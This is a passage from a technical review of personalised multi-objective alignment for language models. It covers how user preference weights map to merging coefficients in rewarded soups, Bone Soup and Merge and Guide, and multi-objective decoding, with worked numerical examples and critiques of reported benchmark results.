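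Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured a related problem in reward models. They took a reward model that handled safety and reasoning well and trained it further on single users' preferences. With this study's data, it predicted those preferences better but became substantially worse at safety and reasoning. Across their experiments, the decline reached 20%. A policy trained with such a reward model could have the same weaknesses, although they didn't train one.

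### Whose taste the raters applied

The text of the study's Appendix A doesn't make clear whether crowdworkers picked the answer they liked better or the one that better fit a criterion they were given. It reports the number of crowdworkers, refers to a picture of the interface, and states that "both are bad" counted as a tie.

The raters were very likely applying assigned criteria rather than their own preferences. The scoring rule requires a separate verdict for each preference in a combination, and the researchers assigned the combinations. Half of them call for an unfriendly answer, which few crowdworkers would have chosen for themselves.

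The study shows that people can recognise the intended traits in a merged model's answers, at least often enough for merging to beat prompting. Automatic scores alone could have rewarded traits that no reader would notice. But no rater declared a preference and then received answers built from it, so the study has no evidence on whether users like what they ask for. Someone who asks for concise answers may find them too thin, and a rater checking for concision would still mark them as a success. In the memory experiment described earlier, people didn't prefer the personalised answers overall.

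### Preferences without degrees

Users in this study could switch a preference on or off but couldn't say how much it mattered, and the scoring rule also counts every preference equally. If a user gives concision a weight of 0.6 and expertise and style 0.2 each, an answer that is better on expertise and style beats one that is better on concision by two verdicts to one, although the second is better on 60% of what the user cares about. The rule also ignores margins, so being barely friendlier counts as much as being a quarter of the length.

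The merges were also easier than the word "conflicting" suggests, because the preferences conflict between users but no combination contains both sides of a pair. A user who wants medium-length answers would need a merge of the concise and informative policies, whose rewards directly oppose each other. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CLIPer* that the rewards for opposite preferences had strongly negative correlations, while rewards from different pairs were mostly close to unrelated. The merging study therefore tested whether three largely separate traits can coexist in one model. It didn't test whether a weight of 0.7 produces more of a trait than a weight of 0.3, or whether the increase is the right size.

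Even separate traits may weaken one another as more are merged. CLIPer uses a small classifier to steer the base model's choice of words, with no specialised policies. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it won 41% of comparisons against policies trained for a single preference, 47% against merges of two and 57% against merges of three. Its win rate against plain prompting stayed between 50% and 54%, which suggests that the merges got worse, not that CLIPer got better. Zhou and colleagues had predicted a similar effect, giving the example of humour being diluted when a humorous policy is averaged with others.

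### What later papers reused

Later papers have used the study's data more than its models. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) trains on the released comparisons and treats the six preferences as six user profiles. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists the study as a benchmark of 50 items, which are the test questions. *PersonaVLM* (2026) uses a version with 1,800 test cases, on which the best of the models it compares scored 49.6% overall. Papers call the dataset P-SOUPS, so results "on P-SOUPS" can come from quite different tests. *PAD* (2024) kept the method but changed the preferences, rebuilding the soups on Llama-3-8B for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as a baseline for its own method.

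Dong and colleagues examined how closely the data resemble real disagreement by comparing them with ratings of Reddit summaries by the five most active human annotators.

| | P-SOUPS | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 53,000 | 179,000 |
| Users | 6, simulated | 5, human |
| Pairs on which any user disagrees with the others | 100% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% disagree with the majority | 98% | 27% |

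The simulated users are also perfectly consistent by construction, whereas Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Personalised reward models improved most over a shared model on P-SOUPS and only slightly on the Reddit data. Good performance on P-SOUPS shows that a method can separate consistent users who always disagree with each other, but does not show that it would help real users.

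Later work has also kept the simulated judges, mostly without the crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues use GPT-4 to judge their filtered soups and, citing earlier studies, describe it as an effective proxy for human evaluation. Shen and colleagues use the same language model, with the same persona description, both to supply the preferences and to judge the results. This lets them vary how much each criterion counts, which Jang and colleagues never did, but any quirk of the model affects both the preferences and the judgments.

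Su and colleagues had six PhD students compare CLIPer's answers with those from prompting on 50 questions, and CLIPer won 65.3% of the time. They asked the students to pick the answer that was more elementary, playful and concise, so the raters were still applying someone else's criteria, as in the original study three years earlier.

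## Why the user's weights are not the right merging coefficients

A system that lets users say how much each preference matters has to turn their preference weights, w, into merging coefficients, λ. Most systems set λ equal to w, although a weight of 0.7 and a coefficient of 0.7 can represent different compromises between preferences.

### A model with two parameters

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A model has just two parameters, x and y (here they don't stand for a prompt and an answer), and two rewards depend on them:

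r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

Let r₁ be helpfulness and r₂ be brevity. Helpfulness reaches its maximum of 0 at (1, 1), which is the helpfulness policy, and brevity reaches its maximum of 0 at (3, −1), which is the brevity policy. The user gives each objective a weight of 0.5.

| Model | Position | Helpfulness | Brevity | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness policy | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
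| Brevity policy | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Equal merge | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best merge | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.857 |
| Trained on the weighted reward | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

The equal merge falls 0.9 short of the best possible model. Changing the coefficients to 0.286 for the helpfulness policy and 0.714 for the brevity policy recovers 0.643 of that. The other 0.257 is lost by staying on the straight line between the two policies, so no choice of λ can recover it. Most of the loss therefore comes from the wrong coefficients, which are much easier to fix than the policies.

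The equal merge is best for a user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.714, two and a half times the weight they give brevity. A user who asked for equal weights gets this merge, even though it suits someone with different preferences.

### Steeper rewards need larger coefficients

Brevity falls off more steeply than helpfulness as the model moves away from its best point. Halfway between the policies, the model has lost 2 points of helpfulness and 5 of brevity, so a step towards the brevity policy gains more than it costs. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, includes a formula for this effect. Suppose each reward falls by k times the squared distance from its own best point, with a different k for each reward. The best coefficient for policy 1 is then

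λ₁ = w₁k₁ / (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂).

Along the line in the example, k is 1 for helpfulness and 2.5 for brevity, so λ = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.25) = 0.286. If the two rewards were equally steep, the k's would cancel and λ would equal w. The next table applies the formula to three users.

| Weight on helpfulness | Best coefficient for the helpfulness policy | Score with λ = w | Score with the best λ | Score with direct training |
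|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | −2.06 | −1.76 | −1.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | −3.50 | −2.86 | −2.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | −3.19 | −2.73 | −2.46 |

From the same derivation, the weighted reward lost by setting λ = w is

w₁²w₂²(k₁ − k₂)²d² / (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂),

where d is the distance between the two policies. Because the difference in steepness enters as a square, moderate differences cost little. With equal weights and one reward twice as steep as the other, the user's λ = w merge falls only 12.5% further below the two maxima than the best merge does. With one reward ten times as steep, it falls three times as far.

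The weighted reward can hide a large change in the answers, though. When one reward is twice as steep as the other and the policies are a distance of 1 apart, moving from the equal merge to the best one raises the loss on the gentler objective from 0.25 to 0.44 and cuts the loss on the steeper one from 0.50 to 0.22. The total changes little because the two changes mostly cancel, but a reader could easily notice the difference in the answers. Rame and colleagues were measuring the total when they found that λ = w came close to the best soup for image captions.

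### When the weights do work as coefficients

The policies in the example trained without any penalty for leaving the reference model, so each reached the peak of its reward. If a strong penalty lets training move a policy only a short way, each reward is nearly linear over that distance, and a steeper reward pushes its policy further. The policies' positions then reflect how steep the rewards are, so averaging the policies with the user's own weights gives about the right compromise. Once policies get near their peaks, their positions no longer reflect that steepness.

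Averaging the policies' log-probabilities is the right way to combine ideal policies for a weighted reward. Shi and colleagues point out that averaging parameters has exactly the same effect if the specialised policies differ from the reference model only in a final linear layer. Real training changes many layers, so averaging parameters is at best an approximation for policies that stayed close to their starting point.

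Setting λ = w should therefore work well when the objectives are similarly steep, the penalty is strong and training is short. BLEU1 and ROUGE, the two caption metrics, are similar in kind. Conflicting objectives, rewards on different scales and long training all make this choice less reliable. Shen and colleagues assume that the right merging coefficients match the user's weights, but in the quadratic setting above, when a user values both objectives, this is true only if the two rewards are equally steep.

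The best coefficients can also depend on the prompt. Kong and colleagues argue that a safe prompt and a risky one offer different trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, so one λ can't be best for both. They attribute a loss of up to 24.7% to setting λ = w, measured on a summarisation task against coefficients chosen separately for each prompt. A single correction applied to every prompt would recover only part of that loss. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores for each prompt probably also inflates the figure.

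### A theorem on parameter merging

In the quadratic example, no choice of coefficients removed all of the loss. Shi and colleagues prove that this can also happen with language models trained with the usual KL penalty. Their Theorem 2 states that for some choice of rewards, preference weights, reference model and neural network, no average of the specialised policies' parameters gives the best policy for the weighted reward. The theorem extends to many other penalties under technical conditions. Soups are therefore not guaranteed to contain every user's best policy, but a proof that a counterexample exists doesn't show that soups usually fail.

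The counterexample for the KL penalty has three possible answers and three objectives. Each objective gives a reward of 1 to its own answer and 0 to the others. The reference model chooses among the answers at random, and β is 1. The network has two layers, always receives the same input, and computes one score per answer, then converts the scores to probabilities. In each specialised policy, each layer has a single weight of 1, and the two multiply to give the favoured answer a score of 1.

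Merging replaces each of those 1s with a λ, so the scores become λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². For a user with weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy needs scores of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The coefficients would then have to be 0, 0.577 and 0.816, which add up to 1.39 instead of 1. Adding a constant to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a positive constant makes the sum of the coefficients larger, and a negative one makes the first score negative, which is impossible for a square.

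| Answer | Reference model | Best policy | Merge with λ = w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 | 33% | 23% | 27% |
| Weight 1/3 | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| Weight 2/3 | 33% | 45% | 42% |

The merge has a weighted reward of 0.365 after the penalty, slightly below the best policy's 0.370. Dropping the requirement that the coefficients sum to 1 would close this gap. The counterexample is therefore better evidence against the usual restrictions on λ than against averaging itself.

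Squared coefficients also arise in practice. Many of these experiments train low-rank adapters, which store a change to the model as the product of two small matrices. If a developer averages the matrices separately and then multiplies the results, coefficients of 0.5 give each policy's change a strength of 0.25, plus cross terms that mix one policy's first matrix with the other's second. If both adapters started from the same random values and stayed near them, the cross terms make up most of the missing strength. Otherwise the merge is weaker than λ implies. Shen and colleagues average the matrices separately for their main method but average the products for a rival method that uses negative coefficients, so the same λ can produce a different model in each.

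Shi and colleagues add that even if some average is optimal, the map from w to the best λ is "intricate", so setting λ equal to w can give worse results. They also show that merging can get worse even when a model's behaviour doesn't change. An attention layer multiplies two matrices, the query and the key, and reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged. When they did this in the last two layers of a model, it behaved the same, but merging performed noticeably worse. Ordinary training from a shared start is unlikely to flip signs like this.

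### What happens when a reward doubles

If r₁ doubles and the user's weights stay at 0.5 each, the weighted reward becomes

0.5 × 2r₁ + 0.5 × r₂ = 1.5 × (0.67r₁ + 0.33r₂).

The user's 50/50 weighting has become 67/33. The factor of 1.5 also makes the penalty count for less, so the policy moves further from the reference model.

In the example with Ana and Ben, an ideal policy trained on equal weights for religious and secular comfort gives the secular answer 40% of the time. If the scores for religious comfort double and the user's weights stay equal, the ideal policy gives the secular answer 12% of the time and the blended one 73%.

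Merging doesn't avoid this problem. With a penalty, a policy trained on a doubled reward moves further, so it has more influence at the same λ. Without a penalty, doubling the brevity reward in the two-parameter example changes neither the brevity policy nor the λ = w merge, but it raises the best coefficient for the brevity policy from 0.714 to 0.833.

Shen and colleagues divide each reward by its standard deviation, but this doesn't necessarily equalise how steeply the rewards change with the parameters, which is what matters for λ. In the two-parameter example, helpfulness varies by 8 points between the two policies and brevity by 20. Dividing helpfulness by 8 and brevity by 20 makes them equally steep along the line between the policies, and λ = w is then the best merge for every user.

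That convenience comes from redefining the weights. The user's 50/50 now means that the whole difference in helpfulness between the two policies is worth as much as the whole difference in brevity. Few users would agree with that if the policies differ greatly in length but hardly at all in helpfulness.

### Uneven steps and dented fronts

Even with a sensible scale and direct training, weights can be awkward to use as controls. Das and Dennis discussed the difficulties in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (1997), long before anyone merged language models. The first difficulty listed in de Weck and Willcox's MIT lecture notes is that evenly spaced weights don't always give evenly spaced results.

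In the two-parameter example with direct training, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 0.25 lowers brevity by 0.3 points, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 lowers brevity by 14.8 points. A user moving a slider in equal steps would see answers stay brief for most of its length and then suddenly get longer. In a later method, Das and Dennis replaced the weights with parameters that don't depend on the scale of the rewards and that give evenly spaced results.

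Weighted sums can also miss parts of a Pareto front. Suppose the available policies score (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1.9, 1.9) on helpfulness and brevity. The third policy is on the front because neither of the others beats it on both objectives. But it lies just below the straight line between them, so no weighted sum selects it. With any non-negative weights that sum to 1, it scores 1.9 and one of the others scores at least 2.

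Kong and colleagues use a different score that can reach such policies. They multiply each objective's shortfall from its best possible score by the user's weight, then choose the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and a best possible score of 3 on each objective, the lopsided policies have a largest weighted shortfall of 1 and the balanced policy has 0.55, so this method selects the balanced policy.

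How much dents in the front matter depends on what the user wants. A system that tosses a coin to choose between the lopsided policies averages 2 on both objectives, which beats the balanced policy. Such a mixture is itself a policy, because a policy is a distribution over answers, so the front of average scores over all conceivable policies has no dents. A user who looks at one answer at a time may still prefer a balanced answer to a coin toss between an unhelpful answer and a long one. The weighted average is the wrong goal for that user, so better coefficients won't help.

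### Bone Soup: training on blended rewards

Xie and colleagues' remedy, Bone Soup, trains one policy per objective before merging, but trains each policy on a blend of all the rewards. Each blend, called a backbone reward, gives one objective a dominant share b and splits the rest equally among the others. With two objectives and b = 0.6, the helpfulness backbone trains on 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and the brevity backbone on 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂.

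In the two-parameter example, the backbones are at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their equal merge, at (2, −0.58), scores −2.601, almost the maximum of −2.6. Each backbone is already a good compromise for its own weights, and merging only has to cover the range from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of 0 to 1.

For other users, the method has to find the coefficients that reproduce their weights. Xie and colleagues put the shares in a matrix B, with one column per backbone, and solve w = Bλ, which gives λ = B⁻¹w. If c is the share of each minor objective, this reduces to

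λᵢ = (wᵢ − c) / (b − c).

With b = 0.6 and c = 0.4, a user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the helpfulness backbone alone. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, and weights of 1 and 0 give 3 and −2. Negative coefficients put the merged model outside the range between the two backbones, which Xie and colleagues see as a way to reach models that ordinary averaging can't.

It is also a risk, since merging in the code-writing experiments described earlier held up until coefficients of about 1.5 and −0.5 and deteriorated further out. In the two-parameter example, the user who cares only about helpfulness gets −0.87 from Bone Soup and 0 from the plain helpfulness policy. *Merge and Guide* has a theorem that fits this pattern: for two quadratic rewards that are each equally steep in every direction but differ from one another, Bone Soup beats a rewarded soup with λ = w over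 at least the middle 71% of the weight range. With b = 0.6, this range runs from about 0.14 to 0.86. A specialised policy may be better for someone with more extreme tastes.

The experiments used reward models to compare Bone Soup with rewarded soups at λ = w. In the table, the area is the hypervolume, the size of the region between the front and a fixed low point, so larger is better. The first three rows are for LLaMA2-7B and the others for the smaller T5-large.

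| Objectives | Area, rewarded soup | Area, Bone Soup | Weighted reward, rewarded soup | Weighted reward, Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 2.11 |
| Helpful, humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 2.06 |
| Faithful, preferred (summaries) | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.89 |
| Factual, relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Complete, relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
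| Factual, complete | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Bone Soup does better in every row, but better coefficients are only one possible reason. Training on blended rewards was also steadier. The policy trained on factuality alone drifted quickly from the reference model and hit the limit that stops training early, while a backbone trained on a blend ended up more factual. Xie and colleagues also push the merged model up to 50% further from its starting point, choosing the distance on validation data. They describe this step only for Bone Soup, and it improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness.

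To isolate the effect of the coefficients, they merged the backbones with λ = w. The main text reports that this did worse than a rewarded soup on one pair of objectives and slightly better on two, while the appendix describes it as worse overall. In both accounts, it did worse than the full method. This is expected from the matrix, because with b = 0.6, a user who asks for 100% helpfulness would get a model trained for 60%. The exact blend seems to matter less, since eight matrices with randomly chosen shares also beat the rewarded soup on all three pairs of objectives in the question-answering task.

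The paper also measures control directly by checking, for every pair of weight settings, whether each reward moves in the same direction as its weight. The rewarded soup passed for 84% of pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Bone Soup passed for all of them. So with λ = w, a user who asked for more helpfulness sometimes got less, or got more of both qualities. The order reversed on factuality and completeness, where the rewarded soup passed for 98% of pairs and Bone Soup for 93%.

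This test is lenient because it ignores the size of each change. In the two-parameter example, λ = w passes for every pair, even though it gives the wrong compromise to all but the most extreme users. A rival method that puts the weights in the prompt had a larger front than Bone Soup on summaries (1.23 against 1.12), but it passed for only 82% of pairs, so its good trade-offs didn't reliably match the user's weights.

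Bone Soup is less flexible than separate policies because every backbone reward contains every objective, so adding an objective means training all the backbones again. Finding b takes short trial runs at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each a fifth of full length, which can increase the total amount of training by as much as 60%. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge answers for one pair of objectives, and it favoured their method, but no people compared the answers.

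### Merge and Guide

*Merge and Guide*, from October 2025, keeps Bone Soup as its first stage and adds a correction during generation. Xie and colleagues argue that parameters affect the output too indirectly for merging alone to give precise control. For each objective, they train a value model that estimates the eventual reward for every possible next token. They merge these value models into one and use it to raise the probability of tokens with high estimated reward.

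They also tested the correction on fixed policies instead of a merge built for each user. At every correction strength, each fixed policy stayed within a small cluster of trade-offs between faithfulness and summary quality, while the merged bases covered a much wider front. The choice of λ therefore still matters when a second mechanism steers the output.

The second stage, in its simplest form, merges the value models with λ = w, which brings back the original problem. Xie and colleagues expect the merged value model to rank answers in about the same order as a weighted average of the separate scores, though perhaps on a different scale. When helpfulness was paired with harmlessness or humour, guidance from merged value models gave rewards above the straight line between those of the original models. For faithfulness and summary quality, a few points fell slightly below the line. These results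 support merging value models, but rewards above the line don't show that λ = w is the best point on the curve.

### Calibrating the coefficients

The selection step in the rewarded soups recipe already compares several values of λ, but for one user at a time. Measuring every objective separately lets a single sweep serve everyone:

1. Fix the units. Choose a scale for each reward that users can understand, and keep it fixed from then on.
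2. Sweep λ. Have merges at several settings answer the same few hundred held-out prompts.
3. Measure every reward. Score the answers on all the objectives, and on qualities such as accuracy that no user would want to lose.
4. Invert the curve. For each user, look up the λ whose measured scores best match the request.

Five merges in the two-parameter example give the following results for two users.

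| Coefficient for the brevity policy | Helpfulness | Brevity | Weighted reward at 50/50 | Weighted reward at 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −10 | −5 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −11.25 | −5.88 | −3.19 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −5 | −3.5 | −2.75 |
| 0.75 | −4.5 | −1.25 | −2.88 | −3.69 |
| 1 | −8 | 0 | −4 | −6 |

The user with equal weights should get a coefficient of 0.75, and the user who puts 75% on helpfulness should get 0.5. Even this coarse sweep gives the first user a score of −2.875, within 0.02 of the best merge. Fitting a smooth curve through the points would get closer and reduce the risk of picking a setting that scored well by luck. The developer should then score the chosen setting on fresh prompts.

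To invert the curve, the developer must decide what a weight means. If it is a rate of exchange between rewards, the right λ is the one with the highest weighted reward, as in the table. But someone who moves a brevity slider to the middle may expect answers halfway between the least and most brief. Halfway on brevity is a score of −10, which requires a coefficient of 0.29. Halfway on helpfulness is −4, which requires 0.71. Unlike weights, a slider tied to one measured reward gives even steps on that reward, but it doesn't control the other reward. If a curve rises and falls, several coefficients can give the same score, and the developer should pick the one that does best on everything else.

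The number of answers a sweep needs grows quickly with the number of objectives. With 500 prompts per setting and steps of 0.1, a sweep takes 5,500 answers for two objectives, 33,000 for three and about 500,000 for five. For five, it would make sense to fit a quadratic surface to each reward instead. Each surface has 15 unknowns, so a few dozen merges should be enough if the rewards vary smoothly with λ.

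Using separate coefficients for different parts of the network can move a merge off the line between its policies, which calibration can't do. In the two-parameter example, a brevity coefficient of 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y reaches the true optimum of (2, −0.6). Kong and colleagues do something similar with a small network that sets the coefficients for each layer based on the text the model is processing. They evolve a population of these networks and score each one on every objective. The user's weights never enter the merge directly, and are only used to choose the network with the best measured result for those weights. They report that their method achieved the best weighted reward among the adjustable methods they tested on all three of their tasks, and improved the score based on the largest shortfall by about 20%.

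A simpler version is to run a separate sweep for each broad kind of prompt. If risky requests need more of the harmlessness policy than recipe requests do, the developer can store two curves and choose between them when a prompt arrives.

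## Combining the models' predictions while the answer is written

Even with well-calibrated coefficients, merging can fail to produce a user's best policy, because that policy is not always an average of the specialised policies' parameters, as Shi and colleagues show in Theorem 2. Their alternative, multi-objective decoding (2024), runs the specialised policies separately and combines their predictions each time it chooses a token. It uses the user's preference weights directly in this calculation, and under some demanding assumptions those weights are exactly the right ones.

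### From rewards to a product of policies

An ideal specialised policy is the reference model reweighted by the reward for its objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

rᵢ(x, y) = β × log[πᵢ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Zᵢ(x).

Anyone who has the policy and the reference model can therefore work out the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, and no longer needs the reward model. The next step is to multiply each reward by its preference weight, add them up, and put the total back into the formula for the best policy. The constants drop out because they are the same for every answer, which leaves

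π_w(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π₁(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^w₁ × [π₂(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^w₂ × …

The weights sum to 1, so the powers of the reference model cancel too:

π_w(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ × π₂(y | x)^w₂ × …

The best policy for the weighted reward is the product of the specialised policies, each raised to its preference weight. Nobody can compute this product for every possible answer, so multi-objective decoding applies it to the next token instead.

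### One choice of token

Suppose the chatbot's reply about grief has reached "You may find comfort in", and the candidates for the next word are "prayer", "family" and "therapy". Ana's policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Ben's gives 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. At equal weights, the product is √(0.60 × 0.05) = 0.17 for "prayer", 0.35 for "family" and 0.17 for "therapy". Dividing by their sum, 0.70, gives "family" a probability of 0.50. A plain average of the two policies gives it only 0.35.

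*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains how averaging the models' predictions differs from multiplying them. A plain average amounts to picking one model at random and sampling the token from it, so the other models may have to continue from a token they would rarely produce. A product favours tokens that are reasonably likely under all the models.

The table shows the product at five settings of the weights. The last column gives the most probable token, which is the one greedy decoding picks.

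| Weight on Ana's policy | "prayer" | "family" | "therapy" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 35% | 60% | "therapy" |
| 0.25 | 12% | 46% | 42% | "family" |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | "family" |
| 0.75 | 42% | 46% | 12% | "family" |
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% | "prayer" |

Greedy decoding picks "family" for every weight from 0.22 to 0.78, so more than half of the slider's range changes nothing at this step. If the system instead samples tokens from the product, their probabilities change smoothly with the weight, but a user who sees only one answer can't easily tell.

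An answer contains many such choices, each with its own thresholds. The policies probably agree on most tokens, and there the weights make no difference. Where the policies disagree, a small move of the slider can change one early word, and the rest of the answer may then change too. A user would see the same answer over a range of settings and then suddenly a different one.

### What greedy decoding finds

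Shi and colleagues justify greedy decoding with their Theorem 1. For ideal policies, the theorem guarantees that the answer with the largest product has the highest probability under the reference model among all answers whose weighted reward is at least some number C. The guarantee is modest because C is the weighted reward of that same answer. No other answer is both more probable under the reference model and at least as good for the user, but many could be much better for the user.

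In the running example, a policy trained on Ana's reward alone writes the blended answer 50% of the time and the religious one 45%. Always taking the most probable answer therefore gives her the blended one, although she prefers the religious one. As the weight on religious comfort rises from 0 to 1, the most probable answer changes from secular to blended at 0.42 and never becomes religious.

The full algorithm can keep several partial answers and compare their products, which gets closer to the most probable whole answer, but the experiments kept only one.

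### When the weights are the right exponents

The derivation assumes that every policy was trained from the same reference model with the same β. If Ana's policy was trained with β = 0.1 and Ben's with β = 0.2, equal exponents give their rewards effective weights of 67% and 33%. A developer who knows both values can correct this by multiplying each preference weight by its policy's β and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Different reference models are harder to correct for because their powers no longer cancel. The product is then based on a blend of the reference models, and moving the slider changes that blend as well as the balance between objectives.

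The simple product is right for the usual KL penalty, but Shi and colleagues derive different rules for other penalties. Under forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, the rule is a weighted harmonic mean, which gives "family" 65% at equal weights instead of 50%.

For some penalties no rule works. Theorem 3 concerns penalties that let a policy drop an answer completely, because the penalty's slope stays finite as the answer's probability falls to zero. For any method that uses only the policies, including parameter merging, there are then rewards for which the result falls short of the best by as much as you like. The paper gives an example with no penalty at all:

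| Answer | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The first specialised policy always writes A and the second always writes B. A user with equal weights should get D, but the policies would be the same if C and D swapped rewards, so they can't be used to tell which of the two is better. A KL penalty avoids this by keeping some probability on every answer the reference model can write. How much probability an answer keeps depends partly on its reward, which helps identify the best answer for a user with mixed preferences even when neither policy ranks that answer first.

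Real policies are never ideal, and Theorem 4 limits the damage. Let L be the largest error in any policy's log-probability for any answer, and let C now be a limit on how far the policies are from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. The theorem says that

shortfall ≤ 2 × e^C × L.

The shortfall is a KL divergence, so it has to be multiplied by β to convert it to units of reward. The factor e^C is unnecessary, because averaging log-probabilities that are each off by at most L gives a result that is off by at most L. Making the probabilities sum to 1 adds at most another L, so the shortfall can't exceed 2L.

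Even the tighter bound isn't very reassuring for long answers, because L is the total error on the worst answer, and errors add up over its tokens. An error of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives L = 2. With β = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 0.4 in reward.

Shi and colleagues also tried policies for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity that they had deliberately stopped training early. Decoding had a higher average score across five qualities than merging did under all four penalties they tested, but it beat the best single policy under only two.

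### Tokens instead of whole answers

Choosing token by token ignores what comes later. Suppose both policies give each of two openings a 50% chance. After the first opening, they agree on how to continue. After the second, one policy gives two continuations 90% and 10%, and the other reverses those probabilities. Token-by-token sampling uses each opening half the time. The product over whole answers gives the first opening 62.5%, because it accounts for the later disagreement.

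Later evidence suggests that this approximation, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation, does little harm. Hamidieh and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 16 prompts token by token, then reweighted them to match the product over whole answers. Reweighting barely changed the combined reward. In all six settings they tried, the token-by-token version was also closer to the policy they wanted to reproduce than the whole-answer product was.

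Combining more than two policies caused a bigger problem. The product reproduced less of the target policy's behaviour, though multiplying all the exponents by a common factor restored much of what was lost. The factor needed grew with the number of policies, at first roughly in proportion to the square root of that number. Weights that sum to 1 may therefore get the balance between objectives about right but still make every trait too weak.

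### Rewards and benchmarks

The main experiments used LLaMA2-7B. For summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, decoding generally reached better trade-offs than both merging with λ = w and the retraining baseline. For a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, decoding beat merging on every pair of objectives but did worse than retraining on the pair of harmlessness and humour.

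The paper's headline result is that decoding earned 12.8% more reward than merging with all three objectives. This figure is only for equal weights, where decoding scored 0.44 and merging 0.39. The percentage also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the policies unchanged but reduce the advantage to 3.6%.

Decoding scored higher than merging in seven of the ten mixed settings that Shi and colleagues report. Merging scored higher in the other three, which all put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. The table shows six of the ten settings. Its last column gives the weighted reward of the best specialised policy used alone, calculated from the paper's scores.

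| Helpfulness / harmlessness / humour | Decoding | Merging | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpfulness) |

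In all ten settings, one specialised policy scored higher than either way of combining the three. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the best reward after subtracting the penalty, because the table shows reward without the penalty subtracted. The specialised policies have probably moved further from the reference model, and combining them dilutes those changes. Still, by the paper's reported measure, a user with equal weights would have done better with the humour policy alone.

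The humour policy scored 1.64 on humour and −0.11 on helpfulness, while decoding scored 0.67 and 0.15. A user who asks for a third of each quality may well prefer the more even result, but a weighted sum doesn't account for that preference.

The last experiment combined three existing Tulu models: a 7-billion-parameter model for code and two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. Merging can't combine models of different sizes. The weights in the table are in the order code, safety, general quality.

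| Model or weights | Coding | Maths | Reasoning | Toxic output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57 / 0.1 / 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 / 0.1 / 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

The paper reports gains of 7.9% to 33.3% for the last combination, but it measures them against the code model alone. In maths, where the gain is largest, both of the bigger models do better on their own than the combination does. In reasoning, all three combinations did better than every individual model, which is a real success given that the models don't meet the derivation's assumptions.

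The equal combination, though, scored lower on coding than any of the three models alone, including the two that weren't trained for code. A user who gave coding a third of the weight would have got worse code than one who gave it none and used only the safety model. Giving the code model more weight did raise the coding score each time, but the weights were a poor guide to how well the combination would code.

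The evaluation used automatic benchmarks for the Tulu models and reward models for everything else, with no human ratings. The reward models that scored the summaries and the chatbot's answers were the same ones used to train the policies.

Shi and colleagues also found that a negative weight on a safety objective can reverse the objective and make the answers more harmful. This is a good reason for a public system to reject negative weights.

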